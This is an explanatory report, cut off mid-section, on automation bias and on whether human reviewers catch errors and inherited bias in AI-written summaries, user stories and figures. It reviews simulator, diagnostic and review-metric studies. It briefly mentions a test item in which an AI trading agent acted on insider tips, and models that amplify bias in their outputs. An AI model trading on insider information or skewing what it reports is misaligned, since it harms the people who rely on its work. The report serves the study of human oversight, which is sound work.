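# Human review of AI-generated work: automation bias and whether reviewers catch inherited bias

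## What automation bias is and what reviewers of AI drafts are asked to catch

Human review of AI-generated work means having a person check an AI system's draft before anyone relies on it. The draft may be a summary of interviews, a list of features for a new website, a report for a committee or a piece of code. These are all work products, meaning documents or artefacts that people make at work and then use in later work. Organisations that draft with AI count on the reviewer to find and correct what is wrong and approve the rest.

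Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself and to discount evidence against it, interferes with human review. Researchers documented it in aircraft cockpits decades before office workers used language models to draft text, and the definition has barely changed since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes users who rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and it concludes that the pattern persists with new AI tools. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 peer-reviewed studies to examine how the bias appears in workplaces that use modern AI.

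### Misuse, disuse and the flight simulator

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that could have helped, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform. Abuse can lead to misuse, for example when a manager gives a reviewer a long AI draft but no time to read it.

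Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a case of misuse and a case of disuse. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut their potential benefits.

A reviewer of AI drafts can fail by accepting wrong output or by rejecting correct output. Someone who rejects every draft lets no errors through but saves nobody any work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of people who work with AI has to measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer judges correctly, measures only whether they catch errors.

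Automation bias shows up as commission errors, where a person accepts or acts on something wrong that the AI produced, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the AI did not mention it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied both by comparing people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

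Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, for a total of 100 such events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and the action to take. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

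| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had to watch the instruments themselves missed 3% of the same events. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%.) The aided students also followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six, although an accurate instrument was on the same screen.

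Even so, on the NASA figures, participants with the aid did better over the session as a whole. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the twelve events where the aid failed. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other twelve. If those rates held as the aid got worse, it would reduce the total number of correct responses once it failed on more than roughly one event in five. That calculation treats every event as equally important. Where one missed problem does more harm than ten caught ones do good, the break-even failure rate is much lower.

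On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 people, so it cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Professional pilots have made the same mistakes as students earning course credit. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 simulator study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which pilots used an automated checklist that called for shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, while a quarter made that error with a traditional checklist. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of modern computerised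 cockpits in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. Afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. This suggests that a reviewer's memory of checking a draft is a poor guide to whether they checked it.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Automation bias is related to several other problems that call for different remedies. The closest is complacency. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias concerns the decision that follows, when people using an imperfect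 aid make commission and omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to too much trust in the machine.

However, automation bias can occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people doing a single task, such as reading a scan or an electrocardiogram. Giving a reviewer one document and no distractions therefore does not guarantee that they will avoid the bias.

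Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person has seen contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They take an example of the strong form from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. In 38 of those cases (about 7% of all assisted estimates), they replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one. In the other 29, following the AI improved the estimate. Requiring reviewers to open the source documents addresses the weak form, but a rule like that would have done little for the pathologists, who had already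 examined the samples.

Anchoring occurs when the first figure, answer or draft a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list it with automation bias as an obstacle to oversight. They say people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring can occur without trust in machines, since a colleague's draft can have the same effect. A reviewer may think poorly of an AI tool, rewrite half its sentences, and still keep its list of topics.

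Some tools have earned trust. People don't re-add a column of figures after a spreadsheet has summed it, nor should they. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly where it reliably outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. They count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output, meaning that someone with the right expertise, making a proper effort, could have recognised the contradiction. If an analyst has twenty minutes to approve a summary of sixty hour-long interviews, whoever set that limit is responsible for most of the errors the analyst misses.

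One objection to the strong form is that people who defer to a machine may just be unsure of themselves, and an unsure person does well to follow a tool with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. The scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular gig-economy incomes like the applicant's, but defers to it anyway because it is usually right. This answers the objection because the officer knows of a weakness that applies to this case. A system's good average record is weak evidence of its accuracy for people who are rare in its data, and with AI drafts those are often the people the reviewer most needs to worry about.

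### Summaries, requirements and user stories

A pilot can check an instruction against a gauge, but Mitchell and colleagues note that users of AI systems built on language models have to judge long texts and code that often have no single correct answer and may contain fabrications presented as fact. Two kinds of draft matter especially because other people build on them.

One is the summary, which stands in for a longer source. Most of its readers will never open the source, so they won't see what the summary leaves out.

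The other is the requirement, a statement of what a system must do or what quality it must have. Some are formal sentences with the word "shall", and *ReqEvolve* (2026) gives the example of a system that shall support 10,000 users at once. Many software teams prefer the user story, a short requirement in the form "As a (role), I want (goal), so that (reason)". *USeR* (2025) traces the format to story cards that Connextra introduced in 2001. In the worked example in Essex County Council's *User stories*, a person with a mobility problem wants to apply for a Blue Badge, a parking permit for disabled people, so that they can park right outside their home and the shops. The story is followed by acceptance criteria, the conditions that show the council has met the need. For example, the applicant must be able to find the form online and understand who is eligible.

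Leaving out even a short user story can do damage. According to the UK government's guidance page *Writing user stories*, teams should use their stories to track everything they need to do and to set priorities, and each story should give the product manager enough information to decide how important it is. Nobody prioritises, estimates or builds a need that has no story, and nobody tests for it either, because the acceptance criteria come from the stories.

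Incorrect items can carry through to later stages of work, as omissions can. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent links a minor change in a program's interface to an unrelated entry in the project's list of issues. The programmer approves the link without checking it. The next stage uses the wrong issue to summarise the change, and a later stage picks human reviewers with the wrong expertise. The case concerns a proposed system and provides no measurements, but each step is ordinary.

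Some drafting tasks need more supervision than others. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that sorting user requests and tracing links between documents were generally reliable, while combining information from several documents and writing new requirements were more prone to unsupported or incomplete output. Good style doesn't show whether a draft is sound. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) found that user stories generated from app reviews matched or slightly beat those of agile experts on readability and understandability, but often repeated or overlapped one another. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) reports coverage and style close to human work, but less diversity. A set of 40 stories can therefore look complete even when several describe the same need.

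#### Example (invented): a council's benefits portal

A city council wants to rebuild the online portal residents use to apply for benefits. Staff interview 60 residents. An AI system summarises the transcripts and writes 40 user stories from them. An analyst must approve the summary and the stories before developers start work.

Five of the 60 interviewees were disabled. Three others had no smartphone.

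One of the 40 stories reads: "As a resident, I want to sign in with a code from a phone app, so that I can apply quickly." Many of the interviewees asked for this. If the analyst approves another story that asks for a chat service no interviewee mentioned, that is a commission error. If the analyst does not notice that no story provides a way to sign in without a smartphone, although all three residents who needed one said so, that is an omission error. The developers then build the app sign-in, the tests pass, and those three residents cannot apply.

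### Inherited bias

The missing story may be a one-off mistake. If the AI regularly leaves out the needs of people who rarely appear in its material, the omission is an inherited bias. This is a systematic slant that passes from training data or source material into an AI's output and, if the reviewer doesn't correct it, into a person's decision.

Bias can enter an AI draft through the model's training data or through the material supplied for the task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) observes that language models learn from vast and often unspecified collections of text and can take on stereotypes and prejudices from them. According to *Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (2025), a model reflects the groups or points of view that dominate its data, the people who label the data can skew it further, and the algorithms can amplify a slant or introduce one of their own. The task material can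 also leave things out. The council's 60 transcripts, for example, contain very little about using the portal with a screen reader, and that gap remains whichever model is used.

Researchers disagree about whether language models only reproduce the biases they receive or also amplify them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases in language models' forecasts with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. It concludes that the models inherited existing human errors, and that the danger is that they will reinforce mistakes people might otherwise have corrected. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models do more than reflect human bias. It cites studies in which models exaggerated the biases of their training data or showed new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models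 over text written by people. The two positions are compatible if forecasting is a task where models stay close to their sources. The difference matters to reviewers because a model that exaggerates bias can turn a mild imbalance in the interviews into a severe one in the summary.

The slant passes from the draft to the reader. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models changed the framing of the source text in roughly one summary in five, and relied too heavily on its opening in about one in twenty. Someone who reads such a summary may decide differently from someone who reads the original. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a loop in which these decisions produce biased outcomes, which then end up in the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model.

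This kind of slant is harder to see than a factual error. If the council's summary gives the wrong number of interviews, the analyst can count the transcripts. But suppose the summary reports that most residents finished their application in one sitting, that several praised signing in by phone, and that some wanted clearer wording about documents. The transcripts support each statement, so the analyst could check every line, find nothing to correct, and approve a summary that is slanted because it leaves out all three residents without smartphones.

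The selection is also not obviously a fault. Three people are 5% of the interviewees, and a short summary has to drop something. Leaving them out might be fair in a report on what most residents like, but it is a serious omission if the summary will guide the design of a portal through which people claim money they are entitled to. To judge the selection, the analyst has to know what the summary is for as well as what the transcripts contain.

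Comparing the draft with its source can show that the AI dropped the three residents, but not that the council interviewed too few disabled people, because a faithful summary of those 60 interviews would have the same gap. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an analyst who missed that gap would not be showing automation bias, since nothing in the transcripts contradicted the draft. To find the gap, the analyst would need a figure from outside the file, such as the proportion of the city's benefit claimants who are disabled.

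## Measuring whether review catches errors

In Skitka's flight simulator, the monitoring aid raised students' total scores, even though students with the aid missed far more of the events where it failed than students without it. Total scores for people who review AI drafts are misleading in the same way, because they combine cases where the AI was right, and the reviewer only had to agree, with cases where it was wrong and the reviewer had to catch the error.

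Two rates separate these cases. The catch rate, or q0, is Pr(person right given AI wrong), and its partner, q1, is Pr(person right given AI right). A low q1 means that the reviewer damages good work. Overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is right:

overall accuracy = Pr(AI right) × q1 + Pr(AI wrong) × q0

If the AI is right on 95% of items, a reviewer's accuracy on those items counts nineteen times as much toward their overall score as their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it therefore scores 95% but catches none of the errors.

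It also helps to count errors as a share of all items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines "opportunity" as the share of items where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and "risk" as the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong. Always taking the person's answer is more accurate than using the AI alone only if the opportunity is larger than the risk.

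### The catch rate with and without AI assistance

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Participants judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which film director fit a set of dates. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

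In the unassisted condition, people saw the question without an AI answer. In the second condition, Top-N, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones. The system filled in answers with high confidence scores, and people could edit these and answer the remaining questions.

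The researchers compared the human answers with the answer each model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice people saw. The unassisted q0 therefore measures how often people working alone, with nothing to review, were right where the model was wrong. It shows how many corrections a good review could keep.

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. Unassisted people had a q0 of 36.7% and a q1 of about 76.2%, which gives:

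0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%

With the candidate answers in front of them, q0 fell to 20.6% and q1 rose by 7.3 points, to about 83.5%. The same sum now comes to 61.7%. Overall accuracy barely moved while the catch rate nearly halved. The published rates work out as follows:

| Outcome per 1,000 items | Unassisted | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
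| Only the AI right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

If human errors were independent of the model's errors, the human and the model would both be wrong on about 130 items per 1,000, with or without assistance. They were both wrong on more items than that without assistance, and on even more with it.

Subtask delegation raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But measured against Gemini's own answers, q0 fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a loss of about two fifths of the corrections, while q1 rose by 11.5 points. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would have adopted the method and missed this loss.

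People seem to have relied on the candidate answers they saw. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on items about which of two replies a user preferred. They could not see the ranking, so the order of the list does not explain this. In one deception item, a trading agent had bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. All three people with candidate answers chose "deceptive", Sonnet's preferred answer, though none put their confidence above 50%. Shi and colleagues describe this as deferring despite doubt.

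The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, but it rose on safe plans. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on factual search questions by 26.3 points, probably in part because Sonnet produced them without web search. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy on the bias and fairness items by more than 30 points.

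Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not causal effects of assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific, a recruitment platform, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. They also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the AI was wrong far more often than it would be on routine office work. The fall in q0 is still hard to dismiss because it is large and appears with two models and two forms of help.

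They also report two mistakes they made that anyone measuring review could repeat. On one dataset, the unassisted condition had about seven answers per question because it included older data, while the assisted conditions had about three. A larger group votes more accurately, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had formatted them differently, but almost none of the answers from subtask delegation. They corrected both mistakes before reporting their results.

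Corrections are also useful only if someone can tell which answers are corrections. Someone who always knew whether to take Sonnet's answer or the unassisted human's would score 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to get close to that score with rules that chose between the two sources, mostly by comparing confidence. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using only the better source.

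### Sensitivity and the response threshold

A reviewer can raise their catch rate without getting any better at spotting errors, just by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong items from right ones, from the response threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before they reject something.

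Suppose every statement in a draft gives the reviewer some feeling that it may be wrong. Wrong statements produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two groups overlap, because some true statements look odd and some false ones look fine. The reviewer has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever falls above it. The hit rate is the share of wrong statements they reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right statements they reject. Where the reviewer only accepts or rejects, the hit rate is q0 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − q1. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′:

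d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person rejects right and wrong statements equally often.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from face memory. One person recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also "recognises" 50% of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct overall and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes more readily. If they reviewed a draft in the same way, the second person would catch more of the errors but would also reject half of the correct material.

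The second person would score higher on a test containing only faulty drafts. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they rarely revised their own ratings, even where they disagreed with the AI's, so a test of review should record what reviewers change as well as what they notice.

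The same arithmetic applies roughly to the results from Shi and colleagues if we treat q0 as a hit rate and 1 − q1 as a false-alarm rate. The fit is only approximate because some items had more than two possible answers, so a person could disagree with the model and still be wrong. With candidate answers, d′ fell from about 0.37 to 0.15, so people became worse at telling the model's errors from its correct answers, as well as more inclined to agree with it. With subtasks, d′ stayed at a little over 0.4, and most of the change was a greater tendency to agree with the model. Telling people to be more suspicious might restore the catch rate with subtasks, though they would also spoil more correct answers. It would not restore the sensitivity lost with candidate answers.

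People sometimes reject too much AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own answer and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their correct answer 80% of the time. They discriminated poorly between good and bad advice, and they rejected too much of it, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so taking more of its advice would have helped them. Measuring only q0 would make reviewers like these look vigilant.

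*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends the approach to unfair outputs. Someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which rejections are hits and which are false alarms.

Where the threshold should sit depends on the stakes and on how common errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets it where it gives the best expected value, which in standard signal detection theory means:

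threshold = [Pr(right) ÷ Pr(wrong)] × [stakes of a false alarm ÷ stakes of a miss]

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence would be if the statement were wrong than if it were right. If half the statements are wrong and a missed error does as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1, and the reviewer should reject any statement that looks more likely to be wrong than right. If only 5% are wrong, the threshold rises to 19, so a reviewer who demands more evidence when errors are rare may be behaving sensibly. But if a missed error then does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should return to 1.

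Hit rates from small tests need adjusting, because a reviewer who finds all four errors in a document has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a hit and dividing by one more than the number of errors, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. It also advises combining results from several documents before judging anyone's sensitivity.

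### When errors are rare

As models improve and their errors become rarer, overall accuracy becomes even less informative about whether people catch those errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are wrong and the rates from Shi and colleagues carry over unchanged. People would catch about 18 of the 50 errors without assistance (a q0 of 36.7%) and about 10 with it (20.6%). Overall accuracy would still rise from about 74% to 80% because q1 is higher with assistance, even though about eight more errors would get through.

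When errors are rare, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are also mistaken. With the rates in *EduPanel*, a reviewer of these 1,000 items would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms. If 350 items were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 154 errors and raise 65 false alarms. Colleagues who find that four out of five objections are unfounded may stop listening, even though the reviewer's ability hasn't changed.

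Measuring q0 with so few errors is also difficult. If reviewers catch 18 of 50 errors under one procedure and 10 of 50 under another, the difference could be due to chance, so a team that waits for natural errors would need several thousand items to compare the two properly. The team can avoid this by seeding errors, which means deliberately placing known mistakes in the material.

The bigger worry is that q0 itself falls as errors become rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare with searches where they appeared about half the time. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but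 their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In individual experiments, making targets rarer has raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

In many of these experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The shift was larger with this feedback, presumably because people who were repeatedly told they were right to report nothing came to expect nothing. Office reviewers who approve AI drafts seldom get such prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for many real settings. They also cite categorisation experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite and counted more and more borderline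 cases as targets. A reviewer who did this would start to flag harmless wording as real errors became rarer.

Research on automation is closer to the reviewer's situation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people get worse at noticing infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. Neither paper deals with people reading AI drafts, but together with the search experiments they suggest that a catch rate measured on an error-prone model may not hold for a better one.

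Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses more to wandering attention than to a cautious threshold for reporting a target. If they are right, shorter sessions might help reviewers more than reminders to be strict.

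*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. This would be expected if people had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets.

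Adding a second reviewer may also help less than expected. If two people each miss 63% of errors independently, both will miss the same error only about 40% of the time. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias and miss the same errors. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

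A catch rate can fall because the drafts contain fewer errors, even if reviewers are no more careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to errors that get through. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the ideal reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft and catches about 92% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the ideal reviewer spends less than a minute on each draft and catches about 15%. In both cases, between eight and nine faulty drafts per 1,000 get through, so the more accurate AI saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

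The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft. A more robust result is that a reviewer who overestimates the AI will check less and let more errors through, regardless of exactly how they search. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, using briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may respond less sharply, but they also have to guess the error rate, and a run of good drafts is weak evidence that the rate is low. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, a team would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

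## How often reviewers correct wrong AI output

In experiments where the right answer was known, people corrected between one fifth and four fifths of the AI's errors, depending on the kind of error. Most of these experiments tested commission errors under fairly easy conditions: the wrong answer was on the screen, the evidence against it was close by, and people had an obvious way to disagree. None measured what reviewers miss when the AI leaves something out.

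### Checking extracted figures against their source

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), resembled routine office work. In it, 2,784 people in the United States checked figures attributed to an AI against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.) The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. Experts had already established the correct values.

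Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers used the first three to shape participants' impressions of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants averaged about 67%, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven figures.

The reviewers' catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong scope. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise, such as the rule that a figure has to cover the whole company. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. With so few tables, each rate rests on very few examples, but the gap between 77% and 31% is wide. Reviewers can catch a misplaced figure just by comparing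 two numbers, but to catch one that breaks a rule, they have to understand the rule and think of applying it to a number that looks fine.

Participants also rejected correct figures when tables were difficult. The AI's figure for BlackBerry's table was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Doing so required knowing the difference between market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions, two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Telling the others to be more vigilant would not have helped, because they lacked that knowledge.

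Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task, including the effort needed to object. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type objected less often, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the response threshold without changing sensitivity much.

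A higher threshold for objecting is harmful where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags, so that objecting creates no extra work for the person who objects. For an office reviewer, objecting usually takes far more work than typing a number. An analyst who decides that a summary has the wrong emphasis may have to rewrite it, and the experiment doesn't show how far the catch rate falls when objecting takes that much work.

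The researchers also varied people's first impressions of the AI. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm views about AI, or may have checked each figure afresh. Many people who started with three wrong figures may also have missed some of the errors, and so had less reason to become suspicious.

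Offering a bonus made no difference either. Half the participants could win £0.75, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it, so the result is weak evidence about larger incentives. A bonus also can't help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognize an error.

Beck and colleagues describe attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. People with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also objected to more correct figures. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

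Scepticism helped in this experiment because more than half of the seven measured suggestions were wrong, but it may not help everywhere. Suppose a sceptic's rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher than an enthusiast's for both wrong and right figures. With four wrong figures out of seven, the sceptic's accuracy would be about one point higher. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, it would be nine points lower. Beck and colleagues did not test people at a low error rate, and they had no survey answers from more than half of their participants.

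Time spent on each table would have been little help to a manager trying to tell good checking from bad. Participants averaged 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, and they averaged 55 seconds whether or not they judged the suggestion correctly.

Every participant saw an AI suggestion for every table, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have read the tables more accurately without one. It does indicate roughly how well non-specialists catch errors in AI-extracted figures when they have the source in front of them. Someone checking a summary of 60 interviews has a much longer source and often no single right answer, so they could easily catch a smaller share of errors.

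### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who knew more about their subject than the people checking emissions tables did about theirs. The physicians had also completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

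Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

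Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval in the preprint of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was also right less often when the recommendations were partly wrong, in 76.1% of cases rather than 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of each error because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with the partly wrong recommendations chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Even that figure may overstate how often physicians caught errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have been misled by it. If those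 who didn't consult it did as well as the group with sound recommendations, a rough estimate is that the physicians who read the wrong advice chose the right diagnosis only about half the time.

These physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because everyone took it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

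Qazi and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI. Their trial compares bad advice with good advice, so the 14-point difference may reflect both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. An organisation deciding whether to introduce an AI tool would need to know how people perform without one.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found even lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

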